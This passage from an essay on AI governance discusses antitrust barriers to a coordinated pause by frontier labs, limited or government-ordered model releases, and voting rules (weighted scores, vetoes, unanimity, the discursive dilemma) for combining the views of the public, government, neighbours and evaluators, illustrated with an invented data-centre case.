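Antitrust law exists partly to prevent this. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. American courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harms, but they condemn some kinds automatically, whatever the motive. Agreements to limit output are a standard example, and Felstead thinks a court might treat a joint pause as an agreement to limit output.

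He tests this on a scheme proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Evaluators would test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause work on it and the other labs would pause work on similar models. They would all resume once they had dealt with the danger and met agreed safety thresholds. If each lab decided for itself whether to pause, the legal risk would be low because there would be no agreement. The scheme would be harder to defend if each lab signed a separate contract with the same auditor, and a formal pact would be riskiest. The features that would make a pause credible, such as firm commitments and penalties for cheating, would also prove to a court that the labs had made a deal.

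A good motive might not protect them from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger public safety. The Supreme Court called this "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and a private association could not reverse that decision for its own industry, even if its members were sincerely worried about safety.

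Even talk of a slowdown has led to a lawsuit. Nine days after Amodei's first essay, Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) described a claim that the four companies had coordinated to slow AI, potentially harming paid subscribers. To win, the plaintiffs will presumably need more evidence than the chief executives' public praise for each other's essays.

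In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the labs' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". They have reason to be suspicious, since a general exemption could also cover agreements on prices or on keeping newcomers out. Sacks raised a related worry when he called the industry a duopoly of OpenAI and Anthropic.

The best reply is that a legislature can give the labs the authority they lack. Felstead writes that a statute requiring every developer to stop at a certain level of capability would largely remove the antitrust problem, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. An earlier article in Lawfare suggested a smaller change, that Congress protect cooperation on safety as it already protects companies that share information about cyberattacks. Cooperation can also be useful well short of a pause, as in the joint safety testing that Felstead (2025)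 discusses in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*.

The administration's approval alone would not be enough for a joint slowdown, because state attorneys general can bring their own antitrust cases and private plaintiffs can sue for three times their losses. In practice, the labs would need an act of Congress. If the public wants a slowdown and Congress does nothing, the labs can't simply agree to follow the public, but each can still slow down alone.

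Amodei seems to have moved closer to the critics. In November he proposed letting the government block training as well as releases, through a defined process. He also wrote that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from liability, which answers half of Sacks's complaint about bargaining. But he disagreed that liability was enough without regulation.

### A model that only some people can use

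Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 looks like a clear case of restraint. The company kept a dangerous hacking tool from the general public and gave it only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software.

But in making that choice, Anthropic also decided, without any public process, which organisations would be safer first. Those with access could look for flaws in their own systems before attackers found them, while the rest had to wait or hope that a supplier with access would fix the software they shared. A hospital in Kenya might well have benefited when a large company repaired an operating system the hospital used, but nobody was likely to look for flaws in the hospital's own billing program.

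The lab may have had no better option. Giving the model to every hospital would almost certainly have meant giving it to some criminals too, and giving it to nobody would have left the flaws unfixed. But a partial release requires someone to choose the recipients, and that choice needs more justification than a decision to wait. A lab should at least publish its criteria and let organisations apply.

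Handing the list to the government changes who has the power but doesn't remove it. Axios reports that Lutnick could change the list of partners he let back into Mythos 5 in June "at any time", so the organisations on it had a reason not to annoy him.

A lab that keeps a finished model from everyone else can still use it to write code and design the next model, and so pull further ahead of rivals and of anyone trying to oversee it. Anthropic's 14-day wait limits that advantage a little, since it covers research on new capabilities. Delaying the training avoids the problem, because then nobody has the model.

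### When the public wants a product and the government doesn't

Trump and the public disagreed about speed, and the public favored caution. In June the positions were closer to the reverse. When Lutnick's order led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5, the company described the model as deployed to "hundreds of millions of people." That figure shows demand, not majority opinion, since people who use a chatbot have not considered whether a foreign intelligence service might misuse it. But suppose a good poll had found that most Americans wanted Fable back.

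The case for restraint in the autumn was that a lab that waits defies nobody and puts nobody new at risk. Defiance and risk can be separate concerns when the government is the one that wants to wait. If officials had merely said they would prefer Anthropic to withhold Fable, the company could have kept it running without defying anyone. It would still have needed to justify the risk, and its users' support would not have been enough, because they could not consent on behalf of a hospital that had never used the model.

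But Lutnick issued an order, so Anthropic could have followed such a poll only by breaking what the government said was the law. A majority could not have given a lab the authority to continue, even though the same majority could have given it a good reason to stop.

*The Captured Exception*, an essay on the June order, makes the best case that a company owed such an order little respect. The president's executive order setting up the voluntary scheme had expressly disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI models, yet Lutnick then imposed a licence on one firm. The essay also points out that Congress exempted export controls from the usual procedures for challenging an agency's decisions. That weakens the argument for obeying a doubtful order until a court has ruled, since a company may struggle to get a ruling on whether the order was reasonable.

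The asymmetry gives Anthropic another reason for having complied. Obeying a doubtful order to stop usually deprives people of a useful product for some weeks, while obeying a doubtful order to build something may put strangers in danger. A lab can reasonably obey an order to stop more readily, and argue afterwards. In this case the loss was fairly small, because the shutdown was short. Fortune (2026) reports that Lutnick said the government had spent the time working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

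That last phrase suggests when holding back would do more harm. The essay compares the order to the licensing of printers in England, which ended in 1695 when Parliament let the law lapse. A printer who obeyed the censor put nobody in physical danger, but he helped the government decide what people could read. If officials wanted a model withheld because it answered questions about them too frankly, the lab would need to justify withholding it, not releasing it.

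### What remains of the asymmetry

Holding back most clearly needs less authority than going ahead when a single lab delays a model it hasn't released. The lab doesn't need anyone's permission, but it does need a reason good enough to give a patient waiting for a cure. The preference of a large and lasting majority can be part of that reason. The lab needs a stronger justification to withdraw a model people rely on or to choose who may use one, and it needs a law before it can agree with its rivals on how fast to proceed.

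A lab could still be justified in going ahead when most people object, because majorities have been wrong about new technologies and the benefits may be worth the risk. But it would have to make that case to the people it was putting at risk, not just rely on its own confidence in the model.

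## Ways to combine the claims when they conflict

When a lab makes its case to the people it puts at risk, they, their government and the lab's evaluators may each give a different answer. The lab then needs a rule for combining the answers. It could follow a fixed ranking that puts the law first, weight the claims and add them up, let a different group settle each kind of decision, give every group a veto, or hold back unless all of them agree.

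### An invented case

An invented example shows how these rules differ. A lab wants to build a data centre in a rural county to train a stronger model. In a careful national poll, 60% of adults oppose the project. The president favours it. The county board approves it by 4 votes to 3, though 70% of the neighbours oppose it. Independent evaluators say that one risk of the planned model is unresolved. No law forbids the lab from building the data centre or training the model.

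### Law first

Under a fixed ranking, the lab follows the law and turns to the next group on its list only where the law leaves the matter open. Altman has come close to proposing this. "The government is supposed to be more powerful than private companies," he said in March 2026, according to Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says ‘Government Should Be More Powerful Than Corporations.’ Which Government?* But he made an exception for mass surveillance. Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026) reports that he promised not to conduct it even if it became legal, because "it violates the Constitution". That fits a ranking with the constitution at the top, but OpenAI, rather than a court, would decide what the constitution forbids.

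In the invented case, the president and the county board agree, but only the board has made a legal decision, which permits the lab to build but does not require it to. The lab builds if a permit settles the matter, but waits if it must then ask the next group on its list and that group is the evaluators.

A ranking that considers only what the law permits lets the lab do as it likes wherever legislators have not acted. In *Anthropic and the Pentagon*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) would address this with new legal limits on military uses of AI that the public finds unacceptable. They argue that the public should not count on either the Pentagon or Anthropic to act in its interest.

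### A weighted score

In *Democracy and Proportionality*, the philosopher Harry Brighouse and the economist Marc Fleurbaey argue that people's power over a decision should be proportional to their stakes in it. They think equal votes are right for general elections, where everyone has roughly the same amount at stake, but not for every decision.

A lab could start with a cruder method, averaging the support for the project across the five groups in the invented case, with equal weight for each. Support is 40% for the public, 100% for the president, 57% for the board (four votes of seven), 30% for the neighbours and 0% for the evaluators until they have resolved the risk. The average is 45%, so the lab does not build. If it counts the president twice, the average rises to 55% and the lab builds.

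Brighouse and Fleurbaey would base the weights on the stakes, which they measure by how a decision affects people's lives, not by their finances alone or the strength of their feelings. The neighbours would count for much more. The evaluators would get no votes for their expertise but could still influence the result by persuading voters.

Stakes also depend on which options the lab is comparing. A neighbour has a lot at stake in whether a data centre is built next door or forty miles away, but no more than anyone else in whether it is built forty miles away or not at all. A lab that asked only whether to build would mix up these two choices.

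Even philosophers who favour weighting disagree about the weights. In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby think Brighouse and Fleurbaey's version faces serious objections, and they defend another that they think fits better with personal autonomy.

The lab should also not treat a group as a single bloc. *The Perversity of Weighted Voting* criticises legislatures that weight each representative's vote by the population represented, because people can then harm their own side by taking part. Suppose 1,000 neighbours favour a project by 510 to 490, and their representative casts all 1,000 votes for it. If ten more opponents move in, the representative still votes yes, now with a weight of 1,010. The score above avoids this by recording the percentage on each side.

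### A different group for each kind of decision

A lab could divide its decisions among the groups that know most about each one, such as neighbours on noise and evaluators on a model's dangers. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes a similar division for AI policy in general, modelled on American federalism, so that nobody becomes "the final arbiter everywhere at once". Communities could reject an AI system's use in their area after an assessment of its effects, while central bodies would audit systems and ban some uses everywhere.

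Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, show how a company might do this internally. They grade how far it has handed a decision to a democratic process, such as a citizen panel:

- At level 0 the company decides alone.
- At level 1 the process gives advice, which the company can ignore.
- At level 2 the result takes effect unless the company changes or vetoes it by a procedure set beforehand.
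- At level 3 the result is binding.
- At level 4 a binding process also starts automatically when a stated condition is met.
- At level 5 democratic processes also decide when and how to use such processes.

A company can choose different levels for different decisions. For example, it might put the release of models at level 2 and the rules for their behaviour at level 4.

This approach needs clear boundaries between decisions and one recognised decision-maker for each. Suppose the lab in the invented case lets the local community decide on the site and the evaluators decide whether the training run is safe. The run then has to wait, but the community's answer is unclear because the board said yes and most neighbours said no. If the board speaks for the community, the lab can meanwhile build the computers and use them for its existing models. But an expensive building intended for a stronger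 model would put pressure on the evaluators to declare the risk resolved.

### A veto for each group, or consent from all

Before a rocket launch, the person at each station calls "go" or "no-go," and a single "no-go" holds the launch. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a similar veto for AI, but only an outside supervisor could use it, and only against actions on a short, published list, such as a training run above a certain size. The rules would state what evidence a stop requires, how long it lasts and how the lab can appeal.

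Giving every group a veto over every part of a project would go much further. Neighbours who cared only about noise could prevent a lab from training a model nearby, even in a quiet building. In the invented case, the public and the neighbours would both block the project. The evaluators might not, because they have called a risk unresolved but have not told the lab to stop. If the lab persuaded the other two groups, it could go ahead with the risk unresolved.

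A rule of restraint unless all agree would prevent that, because it counts doubt and silence as refusal. The closest real proposal is the Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than humans, until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also lists Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, among the supporters. The statement requires agreement from scientists and the public but gives neighbours no separate say. It also leaves a lab to define "broad" and "strong" for itself.

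Since a lab needs less authority to hold back than to go ahead, waiting is a reasonable default. But if every group must approve a proposal, each added group makes approval harder to get. If five groups each independently approved 80% of a lab's proposals, all five would approve only about a third of them. People who would have benefited from the rest could not outvote a single group's refusal.

| Rule | What it needs | Result in the invented case |
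|---|---|---|
| Law first | A law that covers the matter, and a next group where the law only permits | Build if a permit is enough; wait if the evaluators come next |
| Weighted score | Weights fixed beforehand | Do not build with equal weights (45% support); build if the president counts twice (55%) |
| A different group for each decision | Clear boundaries and one voice for each decision | No training yet; build only if the board, and not the neighbours, chooses the site |
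| A veto for each group | Stated grounds, time limits and appeals | Do not build, because the public and the neighbours object |
| Restraint unless all agree | A definition of agreement | Do not build, because the public and the neighbours object and the evaluators have not agreed |

A lab determined to build could do so under any of the first three rules by settling a detail in its own favour.

### When nearly everyone gains but the total is a loss

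Counting people and adding up their stakes can give opposite answers. Suppose a data centre would save one million customers $20 each and cost 5,000 neighbours $5,000 each. In a vote, 99.5% of these people would have reason to support it, but the total losses would be $25 million and the total gains only $20 million.

No one could see the problem from the ballots alone. If each neighbour stood to lose $50,000, the total loss would be $250 million, but the vote would still be 200 to 1 in favour. Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang (2023), in *Voters with Stakes Can Ward Off Bad Candidates*, study how much welfare can be lost when a voting rule uses too little information about what people stand to gain or lose. The loss has no upper limit if the rule uses none of this information, but giving more weight to people with higher stakes sets one.

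*Voting Squared* (Posner and Weyl, 2015) proposes quadratic voting, in which people buy votes at a cost that rises with the square of the number bought, so ten votes cost a hundred times as much as one. This gives people a reason to buy votes roughly in proportion to what they stand to gain or lose. Each neighbour in the example has 250 times as much at stake as each customer, so the 5,000 neighbours would have the voting strength of 1.25 million customers and would win. But each neighbour would pay 62,500 times as much as a customer, and a poor neighbour might not be able to afford it.

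Brighouse and Fleurbaey would allocate votes according to each person's stake in the decision rather than charge for them. They would estimate how well off each person would be with and without the project, convert the two figures in a way that gives extra weight to the worst off, and give the person votes equal to the difference. If everyone then votes for their own interests, the option with the higher total of weighted well-being wins, because each option's votes equal the sum of what its supporters stand to gain. Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that voting is still useful when the stakes are known, because it is often possible to know how much a decision matters to people without knowing which outcome they prefer. For example, a man who lives beside the site clearly has a lot at stake, but he might oppose the project or hope for a job there.

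The dollar totals don't show how much each gain or loss matters to the person affected. For someone earning $21 an hour, $5,000 is about six weeks' full-time pay, while few customers would notice $20. If part of a neighbour's loss is a child's asthma, a price may be the wrong measure altogether.

The sum also doesn't depend on whether anybody compensates the losers. If each customer gained $30, the total gain would be $30 million, and the project would pass the test. The lab could charge customers $25 each, repay the neighbours in full and leave every customer $5 better off. But the sum would be the same if the lab paid the neighbours nothing.

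People left out of this calculation matter too, and so do unlikely disasters. A one-in-10,000 chance that the new model would cause a trillion dollars of damage is an expected loss of $100 million, four times what the neighbours would lose. Nobody knows how to check whether one in 10,000 is right.

### Majorities that contradict one another

A lab might try to simplify a hard decision by breaking it into questions and asking each group about every one. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, explain why this can fail even when everyone answers carefully. Legal scholars first noticed the problem in courts, and List and Pettit call its general form the discursive dilemma. Suppose a defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and he broke it. Two of three judges may find that there was a contract, and a different pair may find that his conduct would have broken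 one. A majority then accepts each condition, but only one judge thinks he is liable.

A lab could face the same problem if it asked three bodies to vote on three statements about a finished model:

| | The risk exceeds the limit | If it does, withhold the model | Withhold the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Government agency | Yes | No | No |
| Citizen panel | No | Yes | No |
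| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each of the three holds a consistent view. The agency thinks the risk exceeds the limit but wants the model released anyway, perhaps to stay ahead of China. The panel would withhold a model that exceeded the limit but thinks this one does not. Their majority views are inconsistent, though. Two of the three think the risk exceeds the limit, two think the lab should withhold any model whose risk exceeds it, and two think the lab should not withhold this one.

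A lab that wanted to withhold the model could count the votes on the risk and the general principle and draw the conclusion itself, while one that wanted to release it could count only the votes on withholding. Each could truthfully say it had followed the majority. Cohen and Suzor objected that Anthropic controlled the questions in its public exercise, but here a lab can control the result by choosing which answers to use, even if every question is fair.

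A cleverer way of counting votes would not remove the problem. List and Pettit prove that, on connected questions like these, no method can meet all three of these conditions and still guarantee a complete and consistent set of answers:

- It accepts any combination of views, as long as each member's own views are consistent.
- It treats all members alike.
- It treats all statements alike.

The lab therefore has to give something up. It could give priority to the votes on the risk and the principle, and withhold the model. But the agency might be surer that this model is worth releasing than it is of any general principle, and would then object to putting the principle first. The lab could let one body settle contradictions, which gives that body extra power. Or it could ask all three to keep talking until their views are close enough for the majority votes to be consistent, though they may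 never get that close.

The lab could also accept a statement only if enough of the bodies support it. With three statements, requiring support from more than two-thirds of the bodies rules out a contradiction, and with three bodies that means all of them. In the example, no statement has unanimous support, so the lab gets no guidance. List and Pettit warn that a group that needed this much agreement would usually be in "a state of suspended animation".

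A lab that consults several groups should therefore announce, before anybody votes, which answers will decide the matter and which will only inform it.

### Who chooses the rule

Even then, the lab would make the announcement, and critics can reasonably object that a lab which chooses its own rule still has the final say. In the data centre case, a lab that wanted to build could adopt a ranking in which a permit is enough, and one that wanted an excuse to wait could require unanimity. Either could then say it was only doing what others had decided.

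Publishing the rule beforehand removes some of that power, because the lab has to choose the rule before it knows which version will suit it. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this to medical trials, in which researchers write down what will count as success before they see the results. They point out that a lab could do this on its own and without revealing anything technical to its rivals.

Publication may also make people more willing to accept the lab's decisions. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) uses "legitimacy" to mean acceptance, and cites a survey in China in which the mere form of legality made people see policies as more legitimate, including the censorship of online speech. If orderly rules can make censorship more acceptable, they can do the same for decisions a lab makes under a rule it wrote to suit itself. Abiri calls this danger "legitimacy-washing".

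The lab could also promise to explain every departure from its rule. Abiri thinks an institution that asks the public for recommendations should have to adopt them or justify rejecting them. Rosenbacke and colleagues would publish the name of the person who overrode a warning, but they write that "if the record can change nothing, the name is decoration." An executive might hesitate to sign a weak excuse, but a lab willing to be embarrassed could still break its rule.

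Outside enforcement would make the rule harder to ignore. Few of the promises labs have made so far can be enforced by the people they are supposed to protect, so this would need new arrangements, such as a contract that lets an independent body stop a training run. Rosenbacke and colleagues admit that such a contract would be weakest when the stakes were highest, since a lab could withdraw from it, restructure or move the work abroad. They suggest that the contract should take effect only after a set number of labs have signed, so that no lab has to stop alone, and that investors, insurers and cloud providers should refuse to deal with labs that stay out.

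But an enforcer can hold a lab only to the lab's existing rule, even if that rule is bad. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what people may post, has a charter and publishes its reasoning. Abiri argues that such a board can improve how Meta uses its power over speech but cannot explain why Meta should have that power. Similarly, if a lab's rule ranked the law first and neighbours last, a judge could enforce it without showing that neighbours deserved to come last.

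Legislation would take the choice away from the lab. Abiri wants the rules for powerful AI systems to come from bodies that people already recognise as entitled to make rules, such as legislatures and agencies. These bodies would adopt the rules in public, give their reasons and revise the rules on a fixed schedule. Citizen panels could help write them. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* also argues that this authority belongs in public institutions, but it leaves open what kind. In the invented case, Congress could require both the neighbours' consent and the evaluators' clearance for any data centre above a certain size. The lab would then need both, whichever rule it preferred.

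But elected government is itself one of the claimants, so a legislature that wrote the rule could put its own wishes first. People who think Congress ignores them on AI would have good reason to expect that. Christiano's argument from equality still favours the legislature over the lab, but it doesn't help people in Kenya. Abiri, who doubts that people everywhere would recognise one global set of rules, would let countries add their own provisions to a shared set, but Kenya would have little leverage to enforce its additions.

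A lab could also give up the choice by handing it to a system of democratic bodies that check one another, the highest level Ovadya and colleagues describe. They warn that if the process is poor, the company could bind itself to a badly made decision. A lab could start with a smaller commitment, such as their example of a decision that binds the company for two years. If a citizen panel chose among the five rules this way, the lab would still have chosen the panel, but it could not change the rule during those two years after finding out that the neighbours objected.
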